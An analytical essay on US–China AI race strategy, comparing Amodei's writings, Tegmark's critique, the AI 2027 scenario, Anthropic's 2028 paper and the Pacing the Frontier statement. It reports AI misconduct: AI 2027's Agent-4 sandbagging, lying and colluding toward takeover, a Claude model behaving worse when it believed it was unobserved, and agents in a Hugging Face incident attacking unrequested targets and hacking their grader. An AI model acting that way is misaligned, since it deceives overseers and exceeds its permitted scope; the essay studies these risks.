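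Chip controls also can't stop theft. In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million came down to a few lines of code, and that he was sure people were trying to steal them. His host, Michael Froman, brought up the cynical view that Anthropic's talk of its mission was all marketing. A cynic could also point out that Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies the controls would hold back.

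### What changed in the 2026 essay

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turned from the benefits of AI to its dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements, which is fair as far as China goes. Amodei still wanted democracies to have predominance in powerful AI and still thought withholding chips from China was the way to get it. He compared selling China chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

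He explained more fully why he fears an AI-enabled dictatorship. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks a dictator with autonomous weapons would no longer depend on people who might refuse orders, and that nuclear weapons might not protect other countries. He thinks drones and cyberdefences would help only a country whose own AI was about as good as the attacker's. He also fears AI surveillance and personalised propaganda. Even a balance of power would not satisfy him, because each government could still use its AI to crush its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

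But the essay also qualifies the 2024 plan. Amodei had wanted the coalition to scale quickly. Now he wanted it to build powerful AI "more carefully" while still moving fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably. He wrote of containing autocracies and had almost entirely dropped the idea of offering them a bargain. He had also become more worried about AI building AI. In 2024 he had guessed that this would matter less than people imagined, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit progress. By 2026 he thought AI might be one or two years from building its successors on its own, and that whoever was ahead at that point might be impossible to catch.

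Amodei's most important qualification is that democracies might also use AI to seize power. Among the actors who might do so, he ranked democracies that are strong in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, and AI companies fourth. He compared an armed democracy to an immune system, which the body needs but which can turn on it, and he noted that some democracies' safeguards were already eroding. He argued that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

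Amodei would ban governments outright from using AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. Existing law may not be enough. He thinks the American constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation in a public place. Nobody could have sorted through that many recordings before, but an AI could use them to work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would therefore support new civil-liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He accepts that democracies may need autonomous weapons, but he wants oversight to prevent a handful of people from commanding a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

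These limits don't fit easily with the rest of the strategy. The entente would give governments military superiority early, but the laws meant to restrain them don't exist yet. The Decoder reported that some critics responded to the essay by pointing to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. The contract shows that Anthropic was already supplying the state before the safeguards Amodei asked for were in place, though it doesn't prove that anyone has abused the technology.

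### Why he thinks stopping is impossible

Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast, because the recipe is simple once someone has enough data and computing power. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. He doesn't see how anyone could persuade them to stop when the technology is so valuable and nobody can enforce an agreement.

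He thinks the democracies could slow down a little if they keep chips and chipmaking equipment from the autocracies, which would give them time to build AI more carefully. This could work for a few years at most, he thinks, since China will eventually make its own chips. Laws and industry standards would also have to stop companies within the democracies from using up the time by racing each other. By September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down on this basis. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic had repeated the demand that democracies lead.

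This is his best reply to people who say a race leaves no room for safety, and also Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting a long lead. But a lead only helps if somebody uses the extra time for safety. Amodei admits that American policymakers had largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation he proposed. Without the regulation, a longer lead over China might just give American companies more time to compete with one another.

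Aschenbrenner's trends give a rough idea of how much time the controls could gain. He estimated that growth in computing power and better algorithms contribute about equally to progress. Suppose the controls stopped China's computing power from growing, while its algorithms kept improving as fast as American ones. China would then advance at half the American speed, and would need six years to build a system that the United States could build in three. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress instead, China would need four and a half years, and the buffer would shrink from three years to eighteen months.

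China's computing power is still growing, and the current lead of some months is much shorter than the one Amodei wants to use.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist whose MIT group has worked on AI safety since 2017, replied to the entente the same month Amodei proposed it. In *The Hopium Wars*, he reads "scaling quickly" as a polite way of saying "racing to build AGI". He argues that if the West does this, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

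Tegmark calls the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks nobody knows how to control AGI. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser, but he argues that if either side builds an AGI it cannot control, both lose. His argument applies even if AGI is far off, as long as it arrives before anyone knows how to control it.

Tegmark gave several reasons to expect that order. He said most alignment work trains models not to say bad things rather than not to want them, which he compared to teaching a Nazi to hide his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, software tools and other programs, and thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. The best models of 2026 work this way. Finally, he challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. A company would have no honest reason to keep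 its plan secret, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner to be able to control AGI.

Amodei's 2026 essay can be read as an answer to that challenge, because it describes a plan. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution of values and principles, hoping to shape their character rather than just list forbidden outputs. Its researchers look inside the models for signs of deception, monitor how they behave in use and publish the problems they find. Amodei also wants laws that make other companies disclose their safety practices. He doesn't claim this guarantees control. He thinks misalignment is a real risk but not inevitable or the likely default, and he accuses pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument" for proof.

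In place of the entente, Tegmark proposes that each country go full speed ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals. Governments would license it as they license drugs and aircraft. An AGI developer would have to show, with numbers, that the risk of losing control was acceptably small, just as regulators require a reactor's chance of meltdown to be below about one in a million per year. Countries would adopt these rules out of self-interest and then press the rest of the world to do the same. He thinks waiting another couple of decades for AGI would be worth it.

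Nobody can currently calculate the chance of losing control of an AGI the way engineers calculate the chance of a nuclear meltdown, so Tegmark's standard would in effect ban AGI until the science improves, as he intends. Its weakness is that it relies on the self-interest of governments, which have good reason to forbid an AGI only if they expect to lose control of it and be overthrown. A government that thinks its own engineers can control AGI has a reason to build it and hope that its rivals obey Tegmark's rules.

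### Adversaries or partners

Some critics of the January 2026 essay agreed with Amodei about chips and the dangers of AI, but objected to his treating China only as an adversary.

One of their complaints is that he holds his opponents to a stricter standard than himself. He rejects confident predictions that alignment will fail, because nobody can work out from first principles how such a new technology will behave. Yet he confidently predicts that cooperation with China will fail, though that situation is also unprecedented. Stopping may be very hard, but surviving without stopping may be very hard too, and he doesn't compare the two. He makes an exception for biological weapons, where he thinks even dictatorships might agree to restraint because they don't want terrorists to have them. It is odd that he doesn't extend this reasoning to loss of control, since a dictator has at least as much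 to fear from an AI that obeys nobody.

The best defense of Amodei's position is that governments already understand the danger of a plague, whereas many officials don't yet believe that an AI could escape control. China's leaders would have to be convinced of the danger from powerful AI before they gave up the advantages of building it.

Other readers thought Amodei was too generous to the United States. His essay came out the same month President Trump was talking about taking Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. Amodei's warning about democracies covers such behavior in general terms, but his strategy still relies on the American government to use its superiority well.

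### How hard alignment is, and how long it takes

A commenter under *The Hopium Wars* suggested that the real disagreement is about whether loss of control is a bigger danger than permanent authoritarianism. The commenter guessed that Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and the chance of near-permanent authoritarianism at 50% to 75% if nobody acts to prevent it.

Suppose that losing control of superintelligence and ending up under a lasting dictatorship are equally bad. Let *r* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first loses control of it, and *g* the chance that, if control works and China is ahead, the result is a lasting dictatorship. If the democracies race and win, the chance of disaster is *r*. If they stop and China carries on, it is *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*, which is higher unless *r* is 1. So Amodei is right that stopping alone is a bad idea, unless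 control is impossible, in which case it makes no difference.

Tegmark, however, wants both countries to stop. If an attempt to arrange this succeeds with probability *t*, and failure leaves China ahead, the attempt is a better bet than racing when *t* is greater than (1 − *r*)*g* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*g*). With the guesses attributed to Amodei, the attempt would need a 60% to 93% chance of success. Tegmark considers it "highly unlikely" that anyone will solve control in time. If that means an *r* of 90%, a 5% to 8% chance is enough. Someone who gives a treaty a one-in-five chance should therefore side with Amodei if they accept the guesses attributed to him, and with Tegmark if they put *r* at 90%, even if their views about China are the same in both cases.

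Assuming that failure would leave China ahead understates the case for seeking a treaty, because the United States could keep building while it negotiated. If the talks didn't reduce its lead, a failed attempt would be no worse than racing without talks, and trying would be worthwhile at any chance of success. Amodei's pessimism about a treaty is a reason not to stop building before one is agreed, but it isn't a reason to avoid negotiating.

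A lead helps only if the leader can solve alignment before the lead runs out. Amodei envisions a lead of a few years at most, while Scher and colleagues think alignment could take decades. If it does, even a lead several times longer than the present one would be too short, and the leader would have to choose between building an AI it couldn't control and letting a rival build one.

Evidence from the labs doesn't settle which estimate is closer. In January 2026 Amodei thought Anthropic could train Claude within the year to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution. He was fairly optimistic that training a model's character would also work in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues gave his view some support in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), which found that teaching older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas sharply reduced the models' own misbehaviour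 in a quite different test. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

Amodei himself also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that researchers were testing it. When they altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. Good results on safety tests are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

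Amodei makes stronger action depend on evidence. He thinks there is a decent chance that much more significant measures will eventually be justified, once there are clearer signs of imminent danger. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On The Adolescence of Technology* asked what evidence would cause China to stop, and how Amodei could find it. Amodei fears that some failures will become visible only when it is too late, because a capable model may hide them. If so, the evidence that could persuade both countries to stop may not appear until the lead is nearly gone.

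## Race scenarios for 2027 and 2028: warning or normalisation

In April 2025, six months after Amodei proposed the entente, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. Its characters must decide what to do about an AI that may be dangerous while a Chinese rival is close behind. Anthropic's *2028*, a shorter policy paper published in May 2026, compares two versions of 2028, one in which the democracies are far ahead of China in AI and one in which China has nearly caught up.

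Kokotajlo's group meant its story as a warning, and Anthropic meant its paper as a case for staying ahead. Critics of race talk think the intention may not matter much, because a vivid story about a race can make the race seem inevitable.

### How the story reaches a vote

Kokotajlo wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the former MIRI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They worked through the story one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played governments and companies.

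The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that can do AI research. AI 2027 measures the effect with a multiplier on algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain's multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, then rises to 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, 4 with Agent-3 in March, and about 50 with Agent-4 in September. Because better algorithms supply only about half of AI progress, a multiplier of 4 roughly doubles the overall pace.

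China is about six months behind in mid-2026, when its government begins to nationalise AI research and sends most new chips to one guarded site. Its spies think they can steal a model's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will tighten security afterwards. They steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027. The US president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has already disconnected its main site from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

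By August, DeepCent is two months behind, and its multiplier is 10 compared with OpenBrain's 25. China's leaders fear losing and want an arms control treaty, but their approaches to American diplomats "lead nowhere". The White House believes it must keep building or "catastrophically lose to China".

In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs, but no proof, that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, which suggests that it was holding back. Tools that read its internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover, some unrelated to its work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent system. Company leaders are interested, but DeepCent is "just two months behind". OpenBrain is now making a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, so a two-month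 pause would give up more than eight years of progress, unless the company ran out of ideas first.

A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee of officials and executives to oversee OpenBrain. The committee has to decide whether the company keeps using Agent-4. Its members can vote to continue without believing that Agent-4 is safe, because they are weighing an uncertain danger against what looks like the certain loss of the lead. The safety team therefore needs much stronger evidence than it would if China were years behind.

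### Two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. In November, China is three months behind and offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. Its leader fears that American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that the AIs themselves may be dangerous. Most Americans favour talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" That month, the committee gives Agent-5 more freedom, partly because China is only a few months behind. The characters therefore treat both the small size of the lead and its growth as reasons to continue.

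Each country's AI then persuades its own military that the other side is building terrible weapons. In 2029 the AIs broker a peace in which both countries switch to a jointly designed successor, which secretly serves the two AIs instead. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the memory shared by Agent-4's copies, brings in dozens of outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies and shuts them down. Their replacement reasons in English that people can read, but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and the company loses its lead. To recover it, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, to move the computers of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain. China wants a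 mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an inspection agency, but do nothing because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in and neither trusts the inspections.

The slowdown therefore lasts only a few months. In February 2028, the president can hold back, make a deal with China or race to defeat it. He chooses the strategy "We win, they lose". OpenBrain has a superintelligence by April, and its staff disagree about whether it is aligned. Some beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close, so OpenBrain tells its AIs to keep designing more capable systems. This time the alignment methods happen to have worked. The two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty, and in 2030 they help to overthrow the Chinese government. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials is left in control of the AIs.

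This ending resembles what Aschenbrenner recommended, with merged labs, government involvement in the project and an American victory before the deal, but Kokotajlo's group doesn't present it as a model to follow. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the group's later work, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* praises the scenario but calls only the race ending realistic, because the slowdown depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

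### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and worries mainly about who will have it. It argues that Chinese labs are short of chips but have stayed within months of American labs by getting around the rules. It says they smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centres, and use thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. If Washington closed these routes soon, Anthropic argues, the democracies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead".

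In the first scenario, Washington has closed the loopholes in its controls. American models are a year or two ahead, most of the world runs on American AI, and the lead gives the democracies time to set rules. Other countries want to join the stronger side, and the United States gains leverage over Beijing. In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, China has put them to use faster in its economy and army, and its cheaper systems have spread through poorer countries.

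Anthropic divides the contest into four fronts: who has the most capable models, who uses AI best at home, whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and who stays politically stable while AI changes the economy. It says little about political stability and considers the models most important, but thinks China could make up for weaker ones by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply.

The paper makes three recommendations to policymakers. The first is to stop chip smuggling, block access to controlled chips in foreign data centres and tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. The second is to punish distillation and make it easier for American companies to detect, for example by declaring it illegal and helping companies share information. The third is to promote exports of American AI.

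Anthropic argues on safety grounds that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner and test them less, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. The committee in Kokotajlo's scenario faces this pressure, and a longer lead would relieve it. With a year's lead, the committee could shelve Agent-4 for three months and still be well ahead.

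Anthropic's evidence suggests that Chinese labs are less careful than American ones, but it doesn't show that a lab becomes less careful when a rival gets closer, or more careful when a rival falls behind. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, which used a common technique for getting round safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

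*AI 2027* raises the opposite possibility. In its race ending, China falls from two months behind to three, and OpenBrain's leaders become less willing to stop. The scenario is fiction, but a lead helps only if somebody uses it to slow down, and nobody does in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028. Neither of Anthropic's scenarios mentions a developer losing control of an AI, and the bad outcome is a Chinese government whose AI follows its instructions.

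Anthropic also objects to the word "race", arguing that it falsely implies a finish line after which one side has won for good, when the contest will go on indefinitely. But in the paper it still describes the competition as "a race for compute", warns of a "neck-and-neck race" and ends by hoping that the democracies are "winning in 2028". Its argument also depends on something close to a finish line. Like Amodei, Anthropic expects a lead to grow by itself, and it thinks 2026 may prove to be "the breakaway opportunity for American AI", in which case whoever is well ahead in 2028 may never be caught.

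### Whether a race story helps to cause a race

Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, makes a version of the normalisation charge. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) treats Aschenbrenner's essays and *AI 2027* as part of the same wave of alarm. He thinks that stories of AI paradise and AI apocalypse both help to sell AI products and policies, and that defence contractors benefit from the prospect of China winning. As an example of fears that the defence community widely shares, he quotes the passage in which the White House decides that it must keep building or lose.

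In the story, that belief helps get everyone killed. But the passage would also fit in a real national-security briefing, and an official could remember the two-month gap and forget the ending. Lindsay puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero", which was a bold forecast in 2025 and looks worse now that AI does a growing share of AI research. His point about how people use such stories doesn't depend on that forecast.

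A different complaint is that Kokotajlo kept too much of OpenAI's outlook. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* replies to a commenter who had pointed out that he left the company over safety. It argues that leaving shows at least one serious disagreement with OpenAI, but not that he had stopped relying on its other assumptions. He could reject the company's conduct and still accept its picture of the future, in which superintelligence is near and a lead of a few months is decisive.

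A footnote in AI 2027 denies mixing prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and adds, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" AI 2027 endorses the choice to slow down over the choice to race, but recommends neither ending as a plan, and it offers prizes for the best alternative scenarios. It also says that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and asks both to publish a ten-page scenario showing what success would look like. Anthropic's paper, published a year later, explains how to stay ahead of China but not how to align a superintelligence, so it doesn't meet that request.

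This defence is convincing about intent, but the charge is about effects, and warning about something can hasten it. A forecast of disaster helps to prevent the disaster only if readers come away thinking that somebody could act differently.

### Who can stop, and who decides

One way to judge whether a text about an AI race warns against the race or normalises it is to ask whether it presents stopping as an option, who gets to make that choice, and what readers recommend afterwards. A warning should show that stopping is possible, while a text that normalises the race omits that option and leaves its readers arguing only about how to win.

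Characters in *AI 2027* repeatedly propose stopping. The safety team asks for it, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, with China joining in. China also seeks a treaty directly in August 2027 and, in both endings, again later that year. In early 2028, the president's options include a deal. Every time, the Americans refuse or the talks fail. This nearly reverses Amodei's argument that nobody could persuade an authoritarian country to stop. Here China wants a deal because it is losing, and the United States, which is ahead, sees no need for one.

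In AI 2027, human diplomats never succeed. The AIs negotiate the only treaties, and one of those is a fraud. A reader could conclude that a deal is possible if American leaders will accept it, or that they never will. AI 2027 was meant to predict what was likely, which left little room for a president who agrees to a deal. The failure of human diplomacy is the best argument for the charge that the scenario normalises a race, but the same argument would apply to almost any honest forecast of a bad outcome.

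In the scenario, a committee of ten makes the decision by vote, although the public mostly wants AI to stop and Congress issues subpoenas. The two endings differ because two members change their minds. This makes the outcome look far from inevitable, but it offers little guidance to readers who aren't on the committee.

Readers of *AI 2027* drew different conclusions. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summed up the race ending as one in which everyone dies because the United States "cares too much about beating China". He disputed how easily the AI wins, but took the warning as intended. MIRI's reviewer had been telling lots of people to read the scenario. One online reader, asking what an ordinary person should do if its premises were right, suggested holding Nvidia shares, moving to the United States and pressing politicians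 to slow down. These are only a few people who chose to write about the scenario, but none of them concluded that America should race harder. Vice President Vance has also read it.

Anthropic's paper does badly on the same test because nobody in it can stop. American policymakers choose whether to tighten the controls on chips and distillation or let China catch up, and the companies, including Anthropic, make no decision about their own speed. In it, Anthropic supports safety talks with China but thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead. A reader who accepts the paper's recommendations will ask for tighter controls and more exports, and nothing in the paper would lead anyone to ask for a treaty or a pause.

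Anthropic's paper gives only two versions of the world in 2028, which makes the contest look like a fixed fact. It could easily have included a third, in which the two countries agree to slow down. Anthropic could fairly answer that a paper about chip controls needn't discuss every possible policy, but this one also describes the world in 2028. Four months after the paper, Amodei himself was asking the whole industry to slow down, which neither version allows for.

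### What Kokotajlo's group recommends now

The AI Futures Project published its recommendations in July 2026 in *AI 2040*, a scenario describing what the group thinks should happen, not what it predicts. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Larsen as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

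The starting date had also moved, from 2027 to 2030. A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explained that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. According to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, 2030, the new default year for fully automated AI research, plays the same role for Larsen. The three-year shift therefore partly reflects whose estimate the group used.

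Their main proposal, Plan A, is an agreement that neither country could cheat on by much. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side could inspect. The group estimates that this would account for 98.5% of chips. Existing companies would keep training models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. They would confine these AIs to secure data centres, use them to work on alignment, and build nothing smarter until they were confident it was safe.

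Alexander gives two reasons why China might agree. It has the same fears about AI as the United States, and since it is behind, an enforced tie would improve its position. Anthropic also thinks China's weakness would make it easier to deal with, but it wants the gap to widen first, whereas Plan A uses the weakness to get a tie.

Plan A does not propose a halt, and it expects an agreement to last a decade or two at most. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, three years after its suspension, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran fared worse. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might also build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade, and better chips and algorithms would steadily make cheating easier. Scher and colleagues would address that last problem by banning research that produces better algorithms, a ban that Plan A is reluctant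 to recommend.

The group has since become more willing to stop first. On 1 December 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate either Plan A or Plan S, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The United States would move to Plan B only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. It would then resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while also trying to slow China down. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than the American lead allows, and he faults Amodei for relying mostly on domestic measures.

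If China wants a deal because it is losing, a pause that lets it catch up would weaken its reason to sign. A short pause that the United States could end at any time would keep most of the pressure on China, but a long one might not.

Readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, raised political objections to Plan A. One called it a "wish-list" and asked which president could make the treaty it recommends, since it had taken someone with Nixon's standing on the right to open relations with China. A sceptic of superintelligence said any one of three developments could justify some international agreement: AI pushing economic growth above 10% a year, AI pushing unemployment above 20%, or a security threat much worse than any so far. Another commenter, perhaps not seriously, thought cooperation with Beijing impossible and proposed a nuclear first strike.

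A commenter on the group's announcement pointed out that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, while Plan A seems to assume that by 2028 they will have adopted the safety community's view that the two are inseparable. If so, Plan A depends on officials first believing in the race and then agreeing to end it.

Kokotajlo therefore wrote the most widely read account of an AI race with China without using the national-race framing. Plan B comes closer to that framing, because "without losing to China" limits how slowly the United States can go. But Plan B is a last resort after a pause and failed negotiations, whereas Anthropic's paper starts from the need to lead.

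## Slowing down while staying ahead: Amodei's position since September 2026

In July 2026, the same month Kokotajlo's group published its plan for a joint slowdown, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asked for the means to slow AI development in case the world needed them. Dario Amodei also signed it, and by the end of November he had written two essays on the same theme. He now wanted American companies, including his own, to build powerful AI more slowly, but he still wanted them to stay ahead of China.

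### What the lab employees asked for

The statement appeared on 28 July, and Mowshowitz reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow them all together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* describes the tools as for use "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026).

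On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly half worked at Anthropic, where signatories made up about 10% of staff, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's Jan Leike and Jared Kaplan signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement.

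Its text mentions competition between countries but doesn't name China. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared an international race to the bottom that no nation would win. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted work on verifiable international coordination to start at once. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, supported pacing but thought the China question could wait until American companies had learned to coordinate with one another.

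Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, and many of its supporters want only a mild slowdown. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, described a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement understated the danger. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, somebody would close it immediately. The statement's vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, but Leicht (2026) complained in November, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to enforce it.

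Amodei remained wary of China when he signed the statement. A few days earlier, he had responded to an industry letter defending downloadable models by warning that authoritarian governments might build stronger AI than the United States. The software developer Simon Willison reported that Amodei also called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

### Why he wanted to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic, posted widely read warnings about the speed of AI development. As late as June, he had described his main policy requests as transparency laws, chip controls and better data on jobs. He admitted that these were not enough but had felt like all that was possible.

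In the September essay, Amodei explains that he did not support calls for a pause in 2023 because he thought nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do both, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine" for research into what goes wrong.

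Two developments convinced him that researchers also needed more time. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its next generation, and that this could outpace people's ability to control it.

The other was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He doesn't dismiss the break-in as OpenAI's failure alone, because milder incidents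 had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

The forecast of 6 to 12 months is Amodei's guess. The incident is better evidence, because it was a concrete case of what he had said in January might justify stronger action. It also affected his view of competitors. If a single bad training run could cause a similar incident at any company, a careful company can't protect the world on its own.

### Three steps and a limit

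His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine the training process as well as the finished model.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
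3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The evaluators matter for the other steps too, because a promise to slow down means little if nobody outside the company can see what it is training. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step needs government help because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

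Amodei also writes in the essay that any slowdown by the democracies must be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian governments, above all China's (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the Americans slowed by more than that, he argues, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, and even if they avoided those dangers, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

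Amodei therefore wants to lengthen the lead over China. He asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), and repeats Anthropic's May proposals against smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres and distillation. He also wants better security at the labs. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed his essay, according to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (The Straits Times, 2026), while Beijing denounced it as an attempt to contain China.

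Shultz objects that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China don't care about losing control of AI. This is partly fair, because Anthropic's evidence about missing safety evaluations concerns Chinese labs and doesn't show that the Chinese government would ignore the danger. Shultz also doubts that American companies are "carefully preventing" misalignment, since OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. The Hugging Face incident, which Amodei uses to argue for slowing down, supports this second objection.

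### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. The lead over China is only about six months.

Suppose American companies lead China by six months, and China keeps advancing as fast as the Americans would at full speed. If the American companies stop, China catches up in six months. If they go at half speed, China catches up in a year, but the Americans make six months of progress in that year, so they have still gained only six months. However much they slow down, the time they gain before China catches up equals their lead.

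Chip controls change this result. Let *L* be the lead, and let *s* and *c* be the American and Chinese speeds as fractions of full American speed. When *c* is greater than *s*, China catches up after *L*/(*c* − *s*), and by then the Americans have gained *L*(1 − *s*)/(*c* − *s*) of extra time. With a six-month lead and controls that hold China to three-quarters speed, the Americans gain eight months by stopping and a full year by going at half speed. If they slow only to China's speed, China never catches up.

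This is the strongest case for Amodei's combination of pacing and chip controls. If the controls work, a moderate slowdown can gain more time than a pause. But this calculation leaves out any effect of America's speed on China's. If Chinese labs keep up partly by distilling American models, as Anthropic maintains, slower American progress would slow them too, and the United States could slow down by more than its present lead without falling behind.

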